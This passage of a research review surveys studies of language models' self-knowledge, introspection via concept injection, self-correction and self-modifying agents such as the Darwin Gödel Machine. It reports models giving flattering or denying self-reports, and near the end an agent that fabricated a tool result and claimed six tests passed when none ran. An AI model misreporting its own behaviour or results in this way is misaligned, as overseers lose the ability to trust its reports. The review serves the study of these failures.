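| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record) |
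| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| Other models' measured rates | | | +0.53 (their average, with no question asked) |

When the models saw only a description, their reports about themselves barely matched their behaviour. Seeing the exact items improved the match, but answers about AI agents in general did about as well (+0.28) as answers about themselves (+0.24), a difference within the margin of error. The models' answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as their own (+0.27).

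A weak result means little if all models behave alike, since there is then hardly anything specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*ₚₒₒₗ / *c*)²

Here *r*ₚₒₒₗ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for capability, where models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and reached about 0.97 on evaluations of whether agents follow policy. On the two policy evaluations, where this share was largest, models did a little better when asked about themselves (+0.11 and +0.22) than about agents in general (−0.09 and +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's rates as well or better overall (+0.24 and +0.21). The models also saw only the opening state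 of these long tasks, so some of the weakness may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

One result is consistent with models having a little self-knowledge. Self-predictions based on the exact items had a correlation of +0.12 with the part of a model's behaviour that the other models' average behaviour couldn't predict. Most of this correlation came from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as proof, because a model could produce the same correlation by interpreting the items differently from the other models.

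Wording a question as "you" consistently made the answer more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a general agent when given only a description, and 0.09 lower when given the items. On capability, they predicted higher scores for themselves. In one test of misuse under pressure, models responded with constant denial to questions about any named model, but gave graded and somewhat accurate answers to the same questions about general agents. The models therefore had relevant knowledge that they did not show when asked about themselves. The experiments could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

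Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' plain self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not exclude a modest gain. Where the frontier models did better, their predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, as one would expect if they had a better general theory of AI assistants.

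### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try teaching them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour, and the models learned to predict some of it. But the training also changed their behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. Correcting the descriptions would take another round of training, which could change the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because a lasting solution needs a description that is still true after the model has learned it.

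The gains were also narrow. Training on rates made models better at stating rates but not at predicting from the exact test items. Training on single prompts helped them predict their response to a single prompt but didn't improve their knowledge of their general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is based on what a model computes in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network that produces the next word or piece of a word. When a model predicts the second character of its answer, that pass may already contain a partly formed answer, and training can teach the model to use it to make the prediction. No single pass contains a rate over a thousand conversations. The weights determine that rate, but measuring it would require running the model many times. Training can give the model a stored figure to repeat, but the figure goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

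This also explains a difference between the two fine-tuning studies. Binder's model could still predict its short answers after fine-tuning changed its behaviour, because it could simulate them anew each time. A self-modifying system that relied on stored facts about its tendencies would need to measure itself again after every substantial change.

### Planting a concept in a network

Behavioural tests can show that a model has no advantage over an outsider, but they can't easily show what caused a report. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the internal state directly. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models. As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The method, *concept injection*, adds a pattern to those numbers:

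1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread in particular.
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Add the bread pattern to its activations from just before this question until the end of the reply.
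5. Run the same conversation without adding anything, to see how often the model claims to detect a thought that isn't there.

A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported detecting an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and identified it correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

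Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the concept took over the reply, and at even higher strengths the text became garbled.

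To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions that it normally answers no. The injections did not increase its yes answers. The injection might also have made the model more inclined to talk about bread, with claiming a detection being the easiest way to do so. A revised prompt told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the success rate hardly changed, at 18 per cent of 50 trials. Detection depended heavily on the explanation in step 3. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

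Another experiment more closely tests whether a model can notice its own mistakes. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

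### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They counted detection and correct identification separately. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. For Llama the highest figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

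The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" accounted for 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

Detection and identification also responded differently to changes in the experiment. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt and did not continue during the reply, Qwen still detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was at a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, and right ones up to about 43 words in. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content. A guess is sometimes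 right because the injection is still pushing the model towards that word.

Their controls also weaken the evidence for detection itself. At many layers, injected models said that another model had been injected about as often as they said they had been. At a setting where detection was strong, Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An injection evidently makes the model more willing to say yes to such questions, but true detections were more common than these absurd answers, so that willingness doesn't explain the whole effect.

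### The part of a network's state that a model can report

Some of what goes on inside a model may be much easier for it to report than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for that part in Claude models, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token (roughly, a word) in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that, on average across a thousand varied texts, makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares them to the few things in our heads that we can describe, such as a plan for a shopping trip, as opposed to things the brain does without our knowledge, such as adjusting our posture.

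In one test the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

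A model can also use information that is missing from the reportable part. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at about the right length, although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines. The report and the behaviour drew on the same information through different routes, so a fault in one might never show in the other.

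Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the injection experiment, and its result is hard to reconcile with the apples. They began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and left the model to name the concept. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". With one lens pattern injected into the user's message only, it named the right concept in most trials. This measures only identification, since the researchers supplied the claim of detection. Lederman and Mahowald object to experiments like this because injecting a concept may make its name more likely without the model recognising anything. One possible reply is that the injected word became likely where the model had to name its thought and not earlier in its reply. The difference between this result and the apples may also come from the choice of model or the kind of pattern, and we can't tell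 which from these experiments.

### How both sets of results can be true

The injection studies concern a model's present states, while *Strangers to Themselves* concerns its habits. A planted concept is active in the network while the model answers, and some of the mechanisms that produce the answer can access it. A tendency to give in to users appears across many conversations and need not be represented in the network during the current one. A model can therefore have real but unreliable access to a few of its present states and still rely on general knowledge of AI assistants when it describes its habits.

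A model can't necessarily report a quantity just because its network is computing it. When Song and colleagues showed a model a sentence and asked whether it was grammatical, the network also calculated how likely each word was as it read. Yet the model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than those of a nearly identical model. The line-length experiment suggests that this is because a network can use a quantity without making it available for the model's reports. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, since the two studies used different models.

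### What this means for finding a fault

If the multiplication model loses carries whenever a product has more than a certain number of digits, asking it about this tendency would probably produce a reasonable account of how language models fail at arithmetic. A log of its past products, marked right or wrong, would be better evidence. The model has no special skill in reading such a log, since Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from other models' records than those models did. A developer could therefore give the log to whichever model reads it best. If there is no log, asking the model about AI agents in general is likely to give an answer at least as accurate as asking it about itself, and less flattering. The flattery matters because a system choosing which of its own faults to work on would tend to pass over the harmful ones.

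Access to its present states could help a model notice an error as it happens. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. If a calculation went wrong at the second step, the wrong number might also appear in the part of the network's state that the model can report. That would locate the fault far more precisely than a low confidence score does. But Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate, and it's unclear how far results with planted concepts apply to errors that arise naturally. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a model could at most report that something is unusual. That could still be useful if it prompted the model to check its work, although the overconfidence of current models suggests that they often miss their ordinary mistakes.

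A system could also get this information without introspecting. The Jacobian lens showed Claude registering a bug in code it had been asked to read and becoming suspicious of search results that contained planted instructions. A system allowed to run the lens on its own activations could read such signals without relying on its own reports, but an engineer using the lens could read them just as well.

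## From noticing an error to correcting it

A model that detects a dropped carry in its long multiplication can correct the product before giving its answer. This self-correction doesn't change the model itself, so it may make the same mistake in the next multiplication. But researchers can grade the answer before and after the revision, which makes self-correction a good way to measure how useful a model's judgement of its own work is.

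### Finding and repairing as separate abilities

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error-finding and correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first logical error, if any, in each. In one solution, the model left out "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. On four of the puzzles, human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, picked the right step (or correctly reported no error) only 52.9 per cent of the time.

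The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its own error was. The model wrote a different step in that place and continued from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this fixed 43.9 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers. Restarting from a random step fixed 20.4 per cent, so part of the gain came from having a second try. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding errors was the main bottleneck. Their results support this, but on every task most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model had been told where the error was.

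They also estimated that, on most of the tasks, correction would fix more answers than it spoiled once the error-finder was right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. A small model that they trained to find errors beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score on any task was 37.7 per cent.

### Errors in a model's own text

Models may miss an error because of where it appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected and gave the right answer. When the same claim stood in its own reply, the model stopped there and left it uncorrected. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

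blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 0.645 across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. These models could correct many of the errors when they appeared to come from a user, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

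Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training examples. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, and fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

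However, Tsui had planted these errors, and the models might never have made many of them. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these. They missed the rest whether the errors appeared as their own or as a user's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) likewise reports that models had trouble locating mistakes in wrong solutions even when given a correct one.

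*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer looks like its own. This may remove the effect of where the work appears in the context, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were still badly overconfident when judging code that another agent had written.

### When checking lowers accuracy

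A revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. A simple model shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first. The checker flags a share *d* of the wrong answers, and the model repairs a share *r* of those. The checker also wrongly flags a share *a* of the right answers, and the model spoils a share *h* of those. If the model leaves every unflagged answer alone, then

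accuracy after revision = *p*(1 − *ah*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, so *p* = 0.7, and let *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.5. The checker flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers and the model repairs nine. If *a* = 0.2, the checker also flags 14 right answers and the model spoils seven, so accuracy rises to 0.72. If *a* = 0.3, it flags 21 right answers and the model spoils 10.5 on average, so accuracy falls to 0.685. The checker catches the same number of errors in both cases, so the extra false alarms alone make checking harmful.

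Revision raises accuracy only when *p* is below *dr* / (*dr* + *ah*). With *a* = 0.2, that limit is 0.75. A model that starts at 80 per cent would drop to 78 per cent with the same checker, because it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. As a model gets better at the task, it needs a better checker or should stop revising. The rates *d* and *a* depend on discrimination, since a checker that can't tell right answers from wrong ones flags both equally often.

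Tyen's results show the same pattern. On the object puzzles, the model corrected 43.9 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 per cent of right ones, even though it was given the true location of every error. It could spoil right answers because some solutions had reached them despite a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculated that revision at these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 per cent, but lower it from 99 to 92.8 per cent. Revision would start to lower accuracy for models above about 87 per cent, although this estimate rests on only 45 solutions that were right at first.

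### Unaided self-correction in 2023

The best-known evidence that self-checking can do harm comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The figures are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

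| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column follows the method of earlier researchers who had reported large gains. They used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one, which sets *a* to zero in the formula. These gains don't show that the model can correct itself, because the method requires already knowing the correct answers. GPT-4 was given only 200 questions from each test, and its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

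Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains. In one writing task, the review instructions explained the task better than the original prompt had. When the researchers put the full explanation in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

The wording of the review also affects whether a model abandons right answers. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) attributes these losses to a cue telling the model that it had been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned none of their right answers when they received a critique of their reasoning without that cue. The test used 20 right answers per model, so it could have missed a low rate of abandonment.

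### What training has changed

Developers can train a model to revise its answers well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with a Gemini model whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it revised. It corrected its answers to 4.6 per cent of all problems, about a tenth of those it had first got wrong, and made its answers wrong on 15.8 per cent, about three-tenths of those it had first got right.

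Training the model on examples of good corrections barely helped. Some of the resulting models learned to leave their answers almost untouched. Others learned to correct the mistakes in the examples but not the different mistakes they made after training. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the model practise correcting its own answers. They first rewarded good second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

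After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The model now changed right answers to wrong ones on only 1.4 per cent of problems, so it must have corrected wrong answers on 5.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone, because the correction rate rose only a little. The model had no answer key during the test, but its training had relied on one throughout.

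Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, and these models often recheck their solutions unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight of these models on five maths tests. They found each point where a model reached an answer and checked whether its later working changed that answer. More than 90 per cent of the time it didn't, and changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2 per cent of cases. The working after the first answer took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains are small for so much extra text, but in Huang's experiments accuracy fell. The models also rechecked easy problems more often than hard ones.

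Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on worked solutions that went over the answer either once or six times, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on solutions with more rechecking were about four points more accurate. Nearly all of that gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction.

These results are compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. Kang measures only what happens after a model reaches an answer, so a mistake that the model catches before then counts towards a good first answer. *FoE* (2026) fits this explanation. Within a model's first solution, 67.1 per cent of its responses to errors were real corrections. In later solutions, the model mostly kept the error or only appeared to correct it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025)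 found that when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. Prompting the model to explain the cause of an error and reconsider its strategy did rescue some failed corrections.

Large gains from unaided revision still turn up. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent when it revised every answer. This is less surprising given the formula, since a model that starts at 17.4 per cent has few right answers to spoil. The starting score is also suspiciously low. Llama 2, an older though larger model, scored 62 per cent in Huang's experiment, so the first attempts were probably well below what the newer model could do. Choosing which answers to revise, instead of revising them all, added only 0.6 points. The paper also distinguishes spotting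 a wrong answer from predicting that a revision will help, because a model that is rightly unsure of an answer may simply produce another wrong one.

### Ten rounds of self-critique

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested whether repeated self-review helps. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, tried to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The 144 runs covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The models worked without help in half of the runs, and in the rest they received one outside check at the third round, such as a single calculation or a fact to compare against.

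DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by edit distance, which is roughly how much of the text differs from one round to the next. In the unaided runs, this measure fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The fall was 84 per cent for Claude, 59 for GPT and 37 for Gemini. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or slipped slightly, so the models were rewording their answers rather than settling on right ones. After the outside check, the measure rose by 28 per cent, from 0.148 to 0.190.

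That rebound shows only that the text changed more after the check, as one would expect with new information whether or not the answer improved. DeVilling reports no accompanying gain in accuracy. The models were small ones from 2024, and he leaves open whether larger models would escape the loop.

He argues more broadly that reflection makes progress only through contact with something outside the model. One of Huang's experiments suggests that this is too strong. GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K problem nine separate times, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent without any outside information. When copies of the model debated one another instead, the same number of responses yielded 83.0 per cent. Separate attempts can go wrong in different ways, so a vote can cancel some of the errors, whereas a model that rereads its last answer still has the old error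 in its context.

### A ranking of evaluators

If a model's own evaluation is a poor guide to which version to keep, the choice has to be based on something else. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the available evaluators from most to least reliable.

| Evaluator | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Works on few tasks |
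| Execution feedback | Test suite, compiler, benchmark | A wrong program can pass every test |
| Learned judge | A model trained or prompted to grade answers | Limited by its own competence, and open to gaming |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | Cheapest and easiest to game |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a system keeps its old result until a new one passes, it can revise thousands of times without accepting a false proof, which removes the spoiling term from the formula. Tests offer weaker protection, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Even a failed test may not show which line to change, so some repair methods add a separate model that predicts where the fault lies. Learned judges can grade almost anything, including essays and advice, but they tend to favour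 longer answers and ones they wrote themselves. Checkers thus tend to be less reliable when they cover a wider range of tasks.

Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest self-improvement has come from systems with evaluators near the top of the ranking. They call this "a qualitative pattern" and say it is not a measured law. That caution is justified because code and formal maths differ from essay-writing in many ways besides having better checkers, and a survey can't separate the effects of those differences. The pattern is compatible with an earlier survey of fewer papers, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

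Chen and colleagues cite the Mirror Loop study as measuring the bottom of their ranking, and write that a single check "restores forward movement". DeVilling's figures show only renewed change, not progress. The ranking also takes the goal as given, but a proof checker can certify a proof of the wrong theorem, and a test suite can reward a feature no one needs.

### When the producer is also the judge

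Models have trouble judging their own answers partly because the errors in an answer and the errors in its review have the same source. Suppose a model has learned to apply a formula in cases where it doesn't hold. It uses the formula in its answer, then relies on the same mistaken belief when it checks the answer. The model may be good at catching slips and still miss this error every time. Chen and colleagues call the general pattern a self-confirming loop. In one case they describe, a training method that rewarded confidence reinforced the model's most confident mistakes the most.

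Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that two judges are each wrong on a share *q* of cases, and that their errors have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If a first and second opinion are each wrong a fifth of the time, both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases when their errors are unrelated and in 20 per cent when their errors coincide completely, in which case the second opinion adds nothing. When a model reviews its own work, the figure is somewhere in between, because a fresh session or a reworded question may change some of its judgements but its weights stay the same.

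Using a different model as the second judge helps less than one might hope, because models' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges. In the example above, that would make both judges wrong in about 7.4 per cent of cases, nearly twice the rate for unrelated errors. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more overlap between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, so the benefit of switching supplier is uncertain. The first paper looked at judgements of which response is better, and the second at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

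*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for grading and found that both tended to make errors on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one grading model. Shared training data, unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders might explain this, but the experiment couldn't separate these causes.

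Execution feedback is a much stronger check than a model's opinion, but it can have the same problem. If the model writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the task, and the program then passes. Chen and colleagues describe a method that tries to avoid this by generating many programs and many tests, and using each group to look for faults in the other.

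## How an agent makes lasting changes to itself

Self-correction lasts only for the current task, but an agent can also make lasting changes to its memory, its scaffold or its weights. Its designers decide which of these it may change, and usually also what it can read about itself and which test a change must pass.

### Lessons and skills kept in memory

The simplest lasting change an agent can make is to save a note about a past failure. In the Reflexion method, an agent writes a critique of its mistake and stores it for later attempts. MARS, the system presented in *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), processes failures in bulk instead. It gives an analyser model the questions the agent got wrong, the correct answers and the agent's reasoning. The analyser assigns each failure to one of six kinds, such as a misreading or a calculation error, and identifies the step where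 the reasoning first went wrong. It then groups the failures by topic and type of question, writes advice for each group, and adds the advice to the agent's prompt.

With GPT-3.5 prompted to reason step by step, this raised accuracy on a reading test called DROP from 74.5 to 81.6 per cent, and on school maths in several languages from 52.9 to 56.4 per cent. The diagnosis accounts for only part of the gain. The analyser writes both brief warnings and hints meant to prompt self-correction, and MARS uses separate validation questions to find which works best for each category. When GPT-3.5 answered without step-by-step reasoning, using the warnings everywhere lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions from 64.0 to 60.7 per cent, so advice based on real failures can evidently do harm. Choosing the advice by category instead raised the score to 65.1 per cent.

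The agent in MARS can change only its prompt. Hou and colleagues set the procedure and the error categories, and they used the benchmark's answer key both to diagnose the agent's mistakes and to test it. The results show what an agent can gain when someone else has already marked its mistakes.

An agent can also store skills. The position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager writes each new skill as a short program and adds it to a library for later use. It keeps track of what it can do and chooses its next task partly by whether it could learn to do it. It made more progress than versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by an expert. Voyager can keep adding skills indefinitely, but it can't change how it learns them.

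### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent's scaffold. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a trial on a coding benchmark. The system started with a single agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. It then created 80 new agents, one per iteration, without changing the model's weights. Each iteration has five steps.

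1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. If an agent's benchmark score is *α* and it already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

   *w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that scores 0.5 and has one child gets a weight of 0.25. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it as the parent.
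2. **Diagnose a failure.** A model reads the parent's code, the log of a failed task and the test results. It proposes one general improvement, phrased as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the new agent.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark that Barkan and colleagues also used, the best candidates attempt a further 140.
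5. **Update the archive.** Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed each parent's logs. The agent therefore supplied less of the self-knowledge than they suggest when they write that each parent analyses its own logs. This model also saw the benchmark's private tests, which the agent did not see while solving tasks. The researchers chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

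The file-editing tool shows how much depends on the later steps, because knowing what was wrong with it was not enough to fix it well. The first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, and o1 proposed finer-grained editing more than once. Agent 24 replaced the old command with one that swaps out an exact piece of text, provided that text occurs only once in the file. It scored 40.5 per cent, and many later agents descended from it. Agent 6 kept the old command, added options for editing by line or by word, and scored only 23.3 per cent. The two agents had different parents, so the editing tool may not explain the whole gap.

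Another change dealt with attempts that produced an empty patch or altered only the test files. The agent added code that checks for both problems and starts again if it finds either, up to three attempts. Ordinary code does the checking, so the fix works even if the model doesn't detect its mistake.

### How much the agents improved

On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0 per cent for the first agent to 50.0 per cent for the best one. OpenHands, a human-built agent using the same Claude model, scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks. A second run used o3-mini to solve tasks from Polyglot, a programming benchmark in six languages, and the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent.

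These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because the search repeatedly tests agents on the same tasks and selects the highest scorer. Some of that agent's lead will come from luck or from fitting those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running the first and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark. The first agent scored 14.2 per cent, almost the same as before, while the best dropped from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent, which still leaves a gain of 16.5 points.

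The improvements carried over to some new settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search that produced it had never used that benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent using the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot run helped other models much less. It raised the Polyglot score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

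OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Having seen the problems can't easily explain why one scaffold beat another with the same model, and the result on Polyglot is further evidence that the gain was real. The faulty tests may have done more damage to the diagnosis, because when a test wrongly rejected a solution, o1 would have been looking for the cause of a failure that had not occurred.

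### What each part of the method contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
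| No archive: each working agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points the full method gained on SWE-bench, so those 19 points didn't require an improved agent to make the edits. The evidence that an improved agent helps is the remaining 11 points and the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3 per cent with the full method and 32.5 per cent when the first agent made the edits. The comparison is not quite even, since a full run cost about $22,000 and each reduced run about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but report no repeats for the reduced versions.

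Removing the archive hurt performance the most. In that version, o1 still diagnosed failures and each agent still edited itself, but a new agent replaced its parent even if it scored worse. It gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, so changes that responded to real failures achieved almost nothing without a way to undo the bad ones. Always choosing the highest scorer as the next parent worked better, but it ruled out improvements that start from a weaker agent. The best SWE-bench agent in the full run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

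### An agent that got round its own test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

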